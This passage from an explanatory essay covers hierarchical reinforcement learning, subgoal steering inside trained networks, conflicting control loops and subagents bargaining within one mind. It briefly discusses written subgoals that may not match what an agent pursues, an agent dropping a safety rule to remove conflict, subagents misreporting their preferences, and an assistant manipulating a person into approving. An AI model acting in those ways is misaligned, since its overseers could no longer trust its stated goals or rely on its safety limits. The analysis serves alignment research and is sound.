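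In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the manager instead chose a direction in a learned internal representation, on the grounds that a worker can shift its state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary place. But nothing guarantees that subgoals learned in this way allow optimal behaviour, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out. Nachum and colleagues got substantially better results with plain states as goals, because the worker could learn from its rewards immediately.

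A worker given a target state no longer chooses between doors, but it can still reach the target in a way that hinders the manager. HIRO's targets describe only the robot's own body, so the worker would lose no reward for knocking a block out of reach on its way to the target, even if the manager needed that block as a bridge.

### Subgoals written in words

In language-model agents, subgoals are now usually pieces of text, and often no separate manager sets them. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *HiPER* that most reinforcement learning for these agents uses no explicit hierarchy. The model picks an action each turn, and any subgoals remain implicit in its reasoning. *Multi²* (2026) instead uses one agent to write subgoals and another to act on them.

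Peng and colleagues combine the manager and worker roles in a single model. Each turn, the model writes whether to keep or switch its subgoal, then the subgoal itself, then an action. Their 7-billion-parameter model achieved a success rate of 97.4% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as cleaning a cup and putting it in a cabinet, and 83.3% on WebShop, a simulated online store. These results were 6.6 and 8.3 percentage points above the best earlier method.

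HiPER abandons reward hiding. During training, the credit for an action depends on how well the overall task goes, not on whether the action served the written subgoal. This helps with the two doors, since a model told to leave the room can still learn to use door B. But training then doesn't directly require the actions to match the subgoal. If the model wrote "find the cup" and went to the sink, and this tended to lead to success, training would reinforce both. So a person who reads the subgoal can't be sure it describes what the agent is working towards.

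The subgoals can also become very short-lived. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models with HiPER's method. By the end of training, the smallest model was replacing a subgoal after a single turn on 55% of all turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop. Earlier researchers had seen the same collapse in learned options. The trolley had a similar problem when its higher loop changed the target speed faster than the lower loop could follow.

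Their remedy, called STAC, adds a small penalty for switching too early and another for keeping a subgoal too long.

| Smallest model, 0.6 billion parameters | HiPER | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Early switches, ALFWorld | 55% of turns | 7% of turns |
| Early switches, WebShop | 60% of turns | 15% of turns |
| Success, ALFWorld | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| Success, WebShop | 61.4% | 69.3% |

With a different model of about a billion parameters, success on ALFWorld rose from 28.6% to 52.1%. Each figure averages only three training runs, so the size of the gains is uncertain. The penalties depend on how many turns a subgoal has lasted, with rough limits of two and eight, and not on whether the agent has achieved it. They make subgoals last longer but don't ensure that the subgoals are good.

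A hierarchy can also develop without anyone designing it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models first consolidated low-level procedures during training and then improved at high-level planning. Dayan and Hinton's maze agent learned in the same order.

### Subgoals inside a trained network

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for subgoals inside networks trained only to predict what comes next.

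In the simpler of the two environments, an agent on a 7-by-7 grid has to step on coloured squares in a particular order. Stepping on a wrong colour ends the attempt. The eight colours come in four fixed pairs, and visiting one pair counts as a subgoal. Each training task has three subgoals. The test task has six, and every transition between subgoals is new. The other environment poses a similar problem for a simulated four-legged robot, which also has to control the forces at its eight joints. In both environments, the agent earns a reward only if it completes the whole sequence.

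The researchers first trained a network to predict the moves of expert agents. The data contained no rewards and no labels for the experts' subgoals. A linear classifier could still predict the current subgoal from the network's activations, the numbers it passes from layer to layer. On the grid, the classifier's accuracy rose from about 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network, compared with 25% for guessing. Perfect accuracy is impossible because the first few steps towards two different colours are often the same.

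They then tried to change the subgoal. At one layer, they replaced the activations e with

e + Ue

where U is a matrix that they had trained for one subgoal, leaving the network itself unchanged. The matrix doesn't contain a route. It shifts the activations by an amount that depends on the activations themselves, and the remaining layers turn the result into a move that suits the agent's current position. When the researchers switched on the right matrices in the right order, the network completed the longer test tasks with a high success rate. Steering worked best near the middle of the network, even though the classifier could still read the subgoal close to the output. So the places where one can read a subgoal are not always the places where one can change it.

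The matrix works like a set point from a higher loop, while the network does the sensing and acting. The design therefore passes the test of whether an agent's goal can be located and changed there.

Up to this point, the researchers had chosen the matrices by hand, using the true subgoals. They next added a second network, the metacontroller, to do this without labels. At each step, it proposes a code z̃, a list of eight numbers, and combines it with the code from the previous step:

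new code = β × z̃ + (1 − β) × previous code

The gate β is a value between 0 and 1. The metacontroller keeps the previous code when β is near 0 and replaces it with the proposed code when β is near 1. It calculates β from the current activations, a summary of earlier activations and the previous code, and then converts the new code into a matrix U.

The researchers trained the metacontroller to improve the frozen network's predictions of the experts' moves, with a penalty on the information in its proposals. A proposal that the gate doesn't use needs no information, so the penalty is lowest when the metacontroller specifies a subgoal once and holds it. During training, the part that made the proposals had access to the expert's entire route, because an expert's subgoal often becomes clear only later. The gate used only past information, so it could also work on new tasks. After training,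 the gate stayed close to 0 for most of each route and jumped to nearly 1 when the expert moved on to the next subgoal, although it had received no labels for when the subgoals changed.

For the test tasks, the researchers replaced the part that had access to the future with a new policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy picks a code, and the network acts on it until the gate opens. They call this internal reinforcement learning. On the grid, it reduces a task of up to 100 moves to about six choices. If each code matched one of the four subgoals perfectly, there would be 4⁶, or 4,096, possible sequences. Sampling individual moves from the network succeeded only about once in a million attempts.

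| Method | How it works | Result within a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | Picks a code and holds it until the gate opens | High success in both environments |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Varies individual moves | Too few successes to learn from |
| Gate always open | Picks a new code at every step | Started well but failed to learn |
| Networks trained together | Trains the metacontroller and the predicting network jointly | Close to zero |
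| CompILE, an earlier method | Looks for subgoals in the raw data instead of the activations | Close to zero |

The failure with the gate always open shows that a subgoal's duration matters, as it did for the language-model agents. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the beginning and never again. It found the subgoals only when it had to work with a network that had already learned to predict the experts.

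Individual codes were much less reliable than one might expect from the main result. In one test with the robot, inserting a code for a particular colour partway through a run raised the share of runs that reached that colour from 23% to 36%. For a transition that never occurred in training, the share rose from 10% to 24%. These codes came from random samples, whereas internal reinforcement learning can search for better ones.

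The predicting network learned these subgoals as part of predicting other agents, and it then pursues whichever one the metacontroller selects. This partly supports the idea that goals are predictions an agent acts to make true. But here the reward for completing the task, not prediction error, determines which subgoals the agent pursues.

It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. Kobayashi and colleagues point to evidence that a language model plans ahead when it writes rhyming poems, but they urge caution because their experiments were so controlled. Their networks had at most eight layers in the main experiments and learned from agents that pursued one subgoal at a time, from a set of only four. The metacontroller also worked better the closer its training examples were to optimal behaviour. Internet text comes from people who have many overlapping goals and often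 pursue them badly, and it has no list of true subgoals to check the gate against.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the metacontroller on a large language model. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026) describes a related method, which applies reinforcement learning to a small set of internal codes in models that handle both images and text. But it picks a new code for every token (a word or part of a word), so the codes don't work as lasting subgoals. If researchers found lasting codes in an agent that also writes down its subgoals, they could change the code, leave the text alone and see whether the agent's actions follow the code or the text.

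## Two subgoals acting on the same variable

The manager in the feudal maze gives its worker one order at a time. In a hierarchy of control loops, many subgoals are active at once, and two of them may need different values of the same variable. Suppose a florist's one-room shop has two heat pumps that can each heat or cool. The pump for the flowers has a set point of 10 degrees, and the pump for the staff has a set point of 20.

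### A temperature that nobody chose

The flower pump has set point r1, gain G1 and output o1, and the staff pump has set point r2, gain G2 and output o2. Both sense the same temperature p, and d is the temperature the room would have without them.

o1 = G1(r1 − p)

o2 = G2(r2 − p)

p = o1 + o2 + d

Substituting the outputs into the last equation and collecting the terms in p gives

p = (G1r1 + G2r2 + d) / (1 + G1 + G2)

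If both gains are 50 and d is 0, the temperature is 1,500/101, or 14.85 degrees. The flower pump's output is 50 × (10 − 14.85), or about −243, so it is cooling strongly. The staff pump's output is about +257, so it is heating strongly. The table shows the results for other gains.

| Flower gain G1 | Staff gain G2 | Temperature p | Flower pump o1 | Staff pump o2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 13.64 | −18 | +32 |
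| 50 | 50 | 14.85 | −243 | +257 |
| 100 | 100 | 14.93 | −493 | +507 |
| 50 | 200 | 17.93 | −396 | +414 |

The room settles at a temperature too warm for the flowers and too cold for the staff. Doubling both gains from 50 to 100 changes that temperature by less than a tenth of a degree but nearly doubles each pump's effort. Raising only the staff pump's gain brings the room closer to 20 degrees but increases both pumps' effort.

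When the gains are high, each pump spends roughly

G1G2 / (G1 + G2) × (r2 − r1)

on opposing the other. The fraction is always smaller than the lower of the two gains. If the flower pump's gain stays at 50, the opposed effort therefore levels off at around 500, however powerful the staff pump becomes. It can grow without limit only if both gains do.

The thermometer shows none of this, because with gains of 50, the equation for p is the same as for a single loop with a set point of 15 and a gain of 100. If the weather turns 10 degrees colder, the room cools by only 0.1 degrees, so an experimenter running the test for the controlled variable would wrongly conclude that a controller in the shop is set to 15 degrees. That single loop would hold the room at 14.85 degrees with 14.85 units of heating, while the two pumps use 500 units between them.

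The same thing can happen one level up, when two higher loops contribute to the set point of one lower loop. Powers and colleagues point out that the lower loop has no problem matching the combined set point, a "virtual reference signal". But both higher loops are left with lasting errors, and neither is of much use to the loops above it. An engineer who inspected only the lower loop would miss this conflict. Powers and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to be a good person, and so tries to be both firm with people and accommodating.

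### Pumps with limits

No real heat pump can change a room's temperature by 257 degrees. Suppose each pump's output is limited to 100 in either direction, with gains of 50 as before. The flower pump reaches full cooling when the room is at 12 degrees, because 50 × (10 − 12) = −100. The staff pump stays at full heating until the room reaches 18. Between 12 and 18 degrees, both pumps run at full power and cancel each other exactly, so p = d. The room is then at whatever temperature the weather alone would produce, such as 13 or 17 degrees.

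Outside that range, one pump has spare capacity, so control returns. At d = 0 the room settles at 11.8 degrees, and at d = 30 it settles at 18.2. An experimenter who tested the shop only in mild weather would conclude that nothing was controlling the temperature.

So far the effort has grown only when somebody raised the gains. Controllers that accumulate error, like the integrator described earlier, escalate without that. *Split parallel control* (Forsman, Adlouni and Skogestad, 2025) simulates two of them acting on one variable, with set points of 50 and 52. The variable stayed at 51 while one controller's output fell steadily and the other's rose. After about 80 minutes the falling output reached its lower limit of 0%, and the other controller took the variable to 52. Someone watching only the variable would have seen it hold steady for a long time and then shift suddenly, although neither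 goal had changed.

Chemical plants deliberately give two controllers different set points for the same variable. Forsman and colleagues give the example of a house with cheap hot-water heating set to 23 degrees and expensive electric heating set to 22. On most days the hot water holds the house at 23 and the electric heating stays off. On a very cold day the hot water reaches its maximum, the house cools to 22 degrees, and the electric heating comes on. The hot water runs first because its set point is higher. Two set points for one variable do harm only when both controllers can keep pushing it in opposite directions.

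Loops can also interfere with each other when their targets agree, because their gains add. If doubling a loop's gain would make it unstable, two identical copies of that loop will be unstable together, even if each is stable alone. A brief error can also leave loops with the same target working against each other, so opposed effort doesn't prove opposed goals. A textbook chapter, GlobalSpec's *PID Controllers, 2nd Edition*, simulates two motors that turn the same shaft, with the same target speed and an integrator each. After a short sensor fault in one controller, its motor ended up braking against the other, and the imbalance remained after the fault ended.

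### More capable loops

Powers considered conflict the most serious thing that could go wrong in a brain, short of physical damage. In his 1973 book, quoted in *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013), he wrote that "the higher the quality of the control system, the more violent and disabling" the conflict becomes. Unlike two rocks that roll into each other and stop, two people pushing on opposite sides of a swinging door each push harder when it moves the wrong way.

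The table supports Powers's claim when both loops improve. When only one improves, it gets closer to its goal while the other gets further from its own. Anyone who measures only the improved loop may think the conflict is solved.

Mansell and Huddy describe Timothy Carey's simulations of conflict between two moving agents. Agent A had to reach a fixed place while keeping away from agent B, and B had to get close to A. When both had low gain, both reached their goals. When Carey raised B's gain, B blocked A's way. When he then raised A's gain as well, the two swung back and forth widely and vigorously. The florist's equation can't produce these swings because it describes loops that have already settled. The simulations also show that a conflict can be absent at low gain and appear only as gain rises.

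There is less evidence from people. Mansell and Huddy expect people who want to overcome a spider phobia to keep a distance from the spider that compromises between their two goals, favouring the one that matters more to them. As of 2020, they planned to test this in virtual reality, using people's ratings of each goal's importance as a first estimate of its gain. They did not expect their model to match every person's movements as closely as in tracking tasks.

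### Reorganisation

Reorganisation, a trial-and-error remedy for lasting error, was part of perceptual control theory in 1960, but nobody could see how random changes would work fast enough, according to Powers's *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back* (2009). Powers found an answer in a 1980 book about how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. The bacterium can't steer, so it swims in a straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It delays the next tumble if the food is getting more concentrated and tumbles at once if the food is getting scarcer, which means it spends most of its time swimming toward the food.

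Applied to control loops, the method changes the weights that determine how strongly each loop's output affects each variable.

1. Give every weight its own small, random rate of change.
2. Let the weights drift at those rates while the loops carry on working.
3. Track the error, averaged over a period much longer than the loops take to respond.
4. While the error is falling, keep the same rates. When it rises, pick new random ones.
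5. Stop when little error remains.

Powers found this method 50 to 70 times as efficient as jumping to random settings in one model with only two weights, and he reports that the advantage grows quickly with more weights. The method needs no knowledge of the surroundings, whereas gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, calculates which direction of change will reduce the error.

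Powers tested the method on a simulated arm with 14 control systems, one for each joint angle. At the start, every system's output moved all 14 joints, so each system disturbed the others. There were 196 weights (14 × 14) to adjust. In the global version, a rise in the systems' combined error changed the direction in which all 196 weights were being adjusted. In the local version, each system adjusted only its own 14 weights according to its own error. Both versions worked, and the local one was slightly faster. By the end, most of the unwanted connections had disappeared, and each system controlled its own joint without disturbing the rest.

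This is less relevant to the florist because the arm's goals were compatible. It can hold all 14 joints at their target angles at once, and its control systems interfered with each other only through the side effects of their actions. No adjustment of output weights will make the florist's room both 10 and 20 degrees. The arm also reorganised only a single layer. *Living Control Systems III Demonstration Instructions* (International Association for Perceptual Control Theory, 2024) includes an extract in which Powers then adds a second and third layer to the arm. He leaves reorganisation out of those versions, explaining that its problems need someone "a little younger and possibly smarter than I".

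A later study by Akgonul, which Mansell and Huddy describe, comes closer to the florist's problem. It simulated 20 agents, each with three levels. The bottom level controlled a single variable. Two middle-level systems jointly determined its set point, and one top-level system determined the set points of both middle ones. Connection strengths were random, so the middle systems could push the bottom level's set point in different directions. Akgonul compared agents that couldn't reorganise with those that could reorganise the middle level and those that could reorganise the top level. Agents that could reorganise regained more control than those that couldn't, and those that could reorganise the top level regained the most.

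A simple case shows why the top level has an advantage. Suppose the florist's top-level goal sends a signal of 10 to the flower pump through a connection of strength 1 and to the staff pump through one of strength 2, which gives set points of 10 and 20. Changing the 2 to a 1 makes both set points 10 and ends the conflict, whereas changing how hard each pump works only moves the room to a different temperature between the set points. The result therefore follows partly from how the model was built, though it does show that a blind search can find the repair. Mansell and Huddy don't report how large the differences were, and another study that replicated the finding used the same software.

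It also leaves open how reorganisation gets to the right level. Mansell and Huddy argue that in therapy it follows the client's awareness, so the therapist helps the client stay focused on the higher goal behind the conflict. Powers once held a similar view but came to distrust it because nobody could explain how awareness moves. In his 2009 account, reorganisation happens wherever the error is. In a conflict, it would then seem to start at the middle level, where reorganisation helped Akgonul's agents less.

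Powers answers that a failure at one level eventually disturbs the level above. If the body can't keep blood sugar steady from its own stores, higher systems sense hunger and look for food, and if they find too little, they start to reorganise too. In the shop, this would work only if some higher loop sensed the consequences of the compromise, such as wilting flowers or staff who resign.

Reorganisation could be dangerous in an AI agent because it doesn't distinguish good ways of removing an error from bad ones. In a 2013 email, printed with the essay, Powers wrote that the reorganising system responds to error, whatever the loop's goal is. Dropping the staff's set point to 10 degrees would remove the conflict as effectively as buying a refrigerator for the flowers. An agent torn between finishing a task and obeying a safety rule could likewise reduce its error by losing the rule. In the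 theory, people have some protection against this, because inherited set points for variables such as body temperature keep producing error until the variables reach them. For similar protection, an AI agent would need safety requirements that its learning could not rewrite.

### Shared means and impossible requests

People use "conflict" for several situations that need different remedies. In Marken's *Cost of Conflict* (2016), an online demonstration, the user moves a mouse to keep a square on the point where two lines cross. After 20 seconds, the computer makes every mouse movement shift the square along the same diagonal. The user's goals for the square's horizontal and vertical positions are still compatible, but the user now has only one means of pursuing both. Trying harder doesn't help. Marken shows that the user can hold the square on one line for a while and then on the other, or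 give up the higher goal of keeping it on the crossing point.

Some cases fall between two subgoals sharing a variable and acting on separate ones. Suppose two heat pumps serve adjoining offices, and each unit of output changes the pump's own office by 1 degree and the one next door by 0.9. To warm one office by a degree without changing the other, its pump has to add 5.3 units of heating and the other pump 4.7 units of cooling. If the wall between them were perfectly insulated, one unit of heating would be enough.

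Marken (1992), in *Conflict and Control*, measured how close such systems are to conflict. If two outputs h and v affect two variables x and y by

x = a1h + b1v

y = a2h + b2v

then the measure is the determinant, a1b2 − a2b1. It is 1 for the insulated offices and 0.19 for the leaky ones. At zero the two outputs have the same effect up to scale, as in the demonstration with the square, and the two goals can't in general both be met. In a cursor task, Marken found that control got worse as the determinant shrank, and a model with two independent loops made almost the same movements as the participant. This happened only while disturbances kept changing. Without them, both the person and the model found the right position. A system can therefore pass a test in calm conditions and fail in use. Its failure also looks just like that of a weak controller, although more training would be the wrong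 cure.

Competition for time or money is simpler. If a coding agent has $100 of computing time, and its tests need $70 and its documentation $50, another $20 solves the problem. In the florist's shop, by contrast, giving both pumps more power makes the problem worse.

Some requests, such as the sepsis task, are impossible no matter what resources the agent uses. An agent can use arithmetic to discover the problem before it acts, then report it or choose which goal to miss. The florist's set points are just as incompatible, but the shop is wasteful because two separate processes keep acting on them.

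AI agents probably run into limits on time and money most often, since nearly every long task has a budget. They also receive impossible requests, because people don't check whether all their requirements fit together. The florist's kind of conflict requires more specific conditions, including a gain for each goal. A single language model given two incompatible goals in its prompt still writes one program, and nothing in the prompt gives each goal a gain, so we can't use the equation for p to calculate where the model will settle. The model might undo its own work from one step to the next, or it might pursue only one of the goals.

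Delegated agents that monitor a running system fit the equation better. Suppose one agent has to keep a website fast, so it shortens the time the site waits for a slow database. Another has to keep error messages rare, so it lengthens that time. If each responds only to its own measurements, they could keep changing the same setting indefinitely. Unlike heat pumps, though, such agents may anticipate each other's moves. An agent that trades for profit while limiting emissions is harder to classify. It might need only a bigger budget for cleaner supplies, or it might have been given targets that no trade can meet.

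### What to look for and what to change

If the control-loop model holds for a group of agents, the first sign of conflict a designer would see is a variable that stays near a value none of the agents was asked to reach. The logs should then record the actions in each direction separately. If the agents make 40 edits that lengthen the website's waiting time and 39 of the same size that shorten it, the net change equals one edit, and a log of only the final settings would not show the other 78.

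A more direct test is to switch off one loop and watch the other's output, which falls if the two were in conflict and rises if they were sharing the load. With the flower pump off, the room warms to 19.6 degrees and the staff pump's output falls from 257 to 19.6. If both pumps had been set to 20, each would have supplied 9.9 units, and switching one off would have raised the other's output to 19.6. The test is safest on a copy of the system, because the loop that is switched off may have been protecting something.

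Two loops can work against each other even when their goals agree, as the two motors did. The textbook's solution is to keep only one integrator and have it divide the work between the motors. For loops with different set points, Forsman and colleagues describe a master controller that moves both set points together, keeping a fixed gap between them, until the variable reaches the master's target. The agents then share one target, which someone still has to choose.

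A set point is often stricter than the goal behind it. If the staff are comfortable anywhere between 18 and 24 degrees, one pump can heat only below 18 and the other can cool only above 24, so they never run against each other. If the flowers really need 10 degrees and the staff need 20, the florist can buy a refrigerator, which turns one variable into two. Without a refrigerator, the florist has to decide whose needs come first. Replacing both pumps with better ones would only raise the electricity bill, and replacing two conflicting agents with more capable models could similarly use more resources without resolving the conflict.

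The repair that worked best for the sepsis teams was a safety specification that one agent had the authority to enforce. This fits the advice, since it put a single decision above the competing subtasks. It may also have worked simply because one agent now had the job of checking.

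## Subgoals that act strategically

Each of the florist's heat pumps responds only to the temperature and can't anticipate the other, so their gains and set points determine the outcome. Suppose the staff pump could predict how the flower pump would respond and choose its own set point accordingly. With both gains at 50 and d at 0, it could choose a set point of 30.4 degrees instead of 20, and the room would settle at exactly 20. The equation for p would still hold, but it wouldn't explain why the pump chose 30.4.

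Control loops and predictive models represent inner conflict as a sum of forces. This may not be enough to describe a subagent, a part of an agent that can usefully be thought of as having its own beliefs and goals. A capable subagent might anticipate the others, bargain with them or misreport what it wants. Richard Ngo, who later proposed goal-models, raised this objection in 2025. His alternative is coalitional agency, a theory in which an agent consists of subagents that cooperate and compete, and each subagent consists of smaller ones.

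### Goals that learn to win

Ngo's first premise is that active inference has no account of strategic interaction between the goals of a single agent. Economists can describe two utility maximizers bargaining or bluffing. An active inference agent, as Ngo understands it, may deal strategically with other agents, but its own goals cooperate with each other. He wants a theory that works the same way for subagents, people, companies and countries. He also thinks the omission matters in practice, because the biggest obstacle to one goal is often another goal, so any goal that can learn from experience should develop ways to avoid or win conflicts.

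Ngo admits that his understanding of active inference is incomplete, but other researchers have been studying how it applies to groups of agents. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (2024) reviews several attempts to combine the theory with game theory, including one in which each agent's predictions depend on the plans of all the agents. In *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (2026), Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues study agents that each minimize free energy with limited information. They prove that the points where the group's free energy stops changing correspond to approximate Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain much by changing its own strategy alone. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) gives conditions under which several connected agents can count as one larger active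 inference agent. These results suggest that active inference could treat the parts of a mind as players in a game, but those players wouldn't necessarily be honest, since everyone can be misreporting in a Nash equilibrium.

Economists had modelled strategic parts of one mind well before this. *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) described two brain systems, one of which has information that the other lacks. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) described a central executive that divides a fixed supply of resources among three systems, each with its own task. The executive has information about one system's need, but each of the other two has private information about its own. Each system performs worse the further its resources are from its need, so the need works like a set point.

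Alonso and colleagues prove that the executive's best rule is to guarantee each system a minimum. A system can get more only if another leaves part of its guarantee unused. Suppose two systems share 10 units and each is guaranteed 5. If they need 3 and 8, they get 3 and 7. The second can't get more by claiming to need 20, and the first has no use for more than 3. The brain could follow this rule without any explicit reports by letting each system draw resources until it has enough or reaches its limit. The model predicts flawless performance on easy tasks and allocations that depend partly on past needs. Alonso and colleagues argue that both predictions match experiments, though other models of limited attention might well predict the same.

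### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

Ngo's second premise concerns how predictive models combine conflicting signals. They usually take an average weighted by precision. Suppose the florist's shop has one heating agent with two equally weighted subagents. One wants 10 degrees for the flowers and the other wants 20 for the staff. The agent sets the heating to the average of the temperatures they report.

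| Flower subagent reports | Staff subagent reports | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 |
| −10 | 30 | 10 |
| −10 | 50 | 20 |

The staff subagent gets the 20 degrees it wants by reporting 30. The flower subagent can answer with −10, and the reports then move apart without limit. If the agent accepts only reports between 0 and 30, the reports end up at those two limits. The temperature is then 15, as it would be with honest reports, but the reports no longer contain any information about what the subagents want. If the agent accepts reports from 0 to 40, the reports end up at 0 and 40, and the staff subagent gets its 20 degrees only because 20 is the middle of the permitted range.

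A subagent can also exaggerate its confidence. If the staff subagent reports 20 with a precision of 9, and the flower subagent reports 10 with a precision of 1, the weighted average is 19. For beliefs, the agent can guard against this by estimating each subagent's precision from that subagent's past errors. A preference for 20 degrees can't turn out to be wrong in the same way, so the agent has no errors to check.

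This is a familiar problem in social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of three people who rate a language model's answer at 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. If the first person reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 they believe is right. The median, or middle rating, is 6 either way, so the first person gains nothing by exaggerating.

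A median needs at least three reports, but the florist's agent could add a fixed one. With an extra report of 15, honest reports of 10 and 20 give a median of 15, and changing the 20 to 30 leaves it at 15. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes a family of rules that use such "phantom voters". Under these rules, no voter gains by misreporting, as long as each wants the outcome to be as close as possible to a preferred point on a fixed scale. So Ngo is right about averages, but the problem is easy to fix for a single variable such as temperature. It is harder to fix when the options don't lie on one scale, because every reasonable voting rule then sometimes rewards misreporting.

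### Alice, Bob and the cake

Ngo's third premise is about utility functions. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, if several utility maximizers form a larger one, then under certain assumptions its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Ngo imagines Alice and Bob, whose utilities are each proportional to how much cake they get. Suppose they have 10 cakes. If Alice gets a of them and her weight is w, their joint utility is

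U = wa + (1 − w)(10 − a) = 10(1 − w) + (2w − 1)a

U is highest when Alice gets all 10 cakes if w is more than a half, and when Bob gets them all if w is less than a half. If w is exactly a half, U is 5 for every split, so the smallest outside incentive could send all the cakes to either of them. Nothing in the formula makes an even split score higher for being fair. Tossing a coin for the cakes would be fair, but an expected utility maximizer can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Whoever lost the toss would also have a reason to back out.

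A commenter objected that if Alice's utility really is proportional to cake, as the example assumes, a 50% chance of 10 cakes is worth as much to her as 5 cakes for certain. She and Bob could gain, on average, by agreeing to give everything to whichever of them turns out to be easier to supply. If each extra cake is worth less than the one before, maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities can also split the cakes between them. With utilities equal to the square root of the number of cakes, equal weights give 5 each, and weights of 2 to 1 give Alice 8 and Bob 2.

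Ngo agreed, but replied that such deals encourage cheating. Alice and Bob would each overstate how hard it is to supply them with cake, and whoever learned they would get no more cake would want to leave. Another commenter argued that rational agents would still choose a merger in which neither could be made better off without harming the other, and that such mergers are utility maximizers. Ngo answered that this may require giving one party power over every decision. People who don't trust each other that much keep some power for themselves, even if the result is less efficient. The third premise is fairly strong as an argument about trust and private information, but as a claim that weighted sums can't divide a cake evenly, it fails for most realistic utilities.

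### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo therefore wants subagents to use procedures that are incentive-compatible, meaning that each subagent does best by following them honestly. In "I cut, you choose", for example, the person who cuts the cake has a reason to cut it evenly. He proposes a different procedure for each part of an agent's decision.

He suggests using a prediction market for beliefs. Suppose a share pays $1 if the old boiler works, and its price is 50 cents. A subagent that thinks the boiler has an 80% chance of working expects to make 30 cents on each share it buys at that price. If it exaggerated by pushing the price up to 95 cents, it would expect to lose money on every share it bought above 80 cents. Subagents that predict well also get richer and so have more influence on later prices.

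A market works less well for plans, because a subagent can profit by correctly predicting one step, but a plan succeeds only if something coordinates all its steps. Ngo suspects that choosing plans by expected free energy would reward subagents for overstating how good their plans are. He suggests an auction instead, in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and then receive the reward it earns. A subagent that bids 10 for a plan worth 6 loses 4. One commenter pointed out that a subagent might still overbid to mislead its rivals if doing so benefited it later.

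No later outcome can settle a bet about values, so Ngo suggests that subagents vote on them. He favours a random ballot, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord had proposed for decisions under moral uncertainty. The agent draws one vote at random and adopts that voter's choice. A vote matters only if it is drawn, so without any deals a subagent has no reason to vote for anything but its favourite. But subagents can do better by compromising. Suppose two of them each value their own favourite at 1, the other's at 0 and a third option at 0.7. Voting for their favourites gives each an average of 0.5, so both gain by switching to the third option. This bargaining gives subagents a reason to exaggerate again, because one that starts from an extreme position can demand more for giving it up.

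Ngo's central hypothesis is that ideal utility maximizers bargaining over how to make decisions together would often arrive at something like this combination. One could then treat the market's prices as the whole agent's beliefs and the vote results as its goals. He supports the hypothesis with earlier work by Andrew Critch, in which agents who disagree about the future bet their influence over joint decisions. But nobody has proved it, and Ngo calls his own work vague and tentative.

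### What a coalition's members can gain

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) proves some narrower results. The paper represents each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, in which higher probability means stronger preference. A subagent's welfare is the average log-probability it gives to what happens. A coalition can combine its members by linear pooling, which averages their probabilities, or by logarithmic pooling, which raises each member's probabilities to the power of that member's weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

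Suppose two subagents with equal weight are choosing between the boiler, the heat pump and insulation.

| Outcome | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler | 9% | 1% | 5% | 3.1% |
| Heat pump | 1% | 9% | 5% | 3.1% |
| Insulation | 90% | 90% | 90% | 93.8% |

Each subagent has a welfare of −0.36 acting alone, −0.45 under linear pooling and −0.32 under logarithmic pooling, so both gain by joining only if the pooling is logarithmic. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make some members better off without harming others, and that logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone only if there are at least three possible outcomes. In this example, the subagents gain because pooling strengthens a preference they already share. The florist's subagents, one insisting on 10 degrees and the other on 20, have no shared preference to strengthen.

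For some groups of subagents, no choice of weights benefits every member. A subagent can also gain from joining a coalition while one of its own subagents loses, which is awkward for a theory that is meant to work the same way at every level. The model takes each subagent's distribution as given, so it can't show whether a subagent would gain by misreporting, which is Ngo's main concern about averaging.

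Lee and colleagues also apply the model to the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to elicit the opposite character. They prove that if developers increase the weight of a benevolent persona enough while the language model's overall behaviour stays almost the same, the weight of some opposed persona must also rise, unless other benevolent personas lose weight. The result depends heavily on the behaviour staying almost the same, because something must then offset the increase in the benevolent persona's weight. The personas are components of a mathematical model and need not be identifiable inside a real network.

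### Aligning with a divided mind

Jan Kulveit proposed a similar picture of people in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018). In his model, a person's motivations come from many subprograms. Much like a control loop, each subprogram tracks a variable, such as hunger or social status, predicts a desirable value for it and signals an error when the actual value differs. But Kulveit thinks some subprograms have enough computing power to model the others, and that they end up competing inside the same mind.

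If so, it is hard to learn a person's values from their behavior. Their choices are the outcome of a game between subagents, and such outcomes generally don't maximize any one utility function. Someone whose subagents are deadlocked may do nothing, which an AI system could mistake for indifference. People also want things partly because they imagine that others want them to, so it might be easier to learn the values of a group of five friends than those of one friend alone.

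It is also unclear what it would mean to align an AI system with such a person. Kulveit distinguishes four possibilities, which the earlier restaurant example can illustrate if an AI assistant has to order dinner for the person on a diet.

| What the assistant aligns with | How it might choose dinner | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the person will approve of, without asking them | Predicts which meal they will approve of | A very capable assistant could manipulate them into approving |
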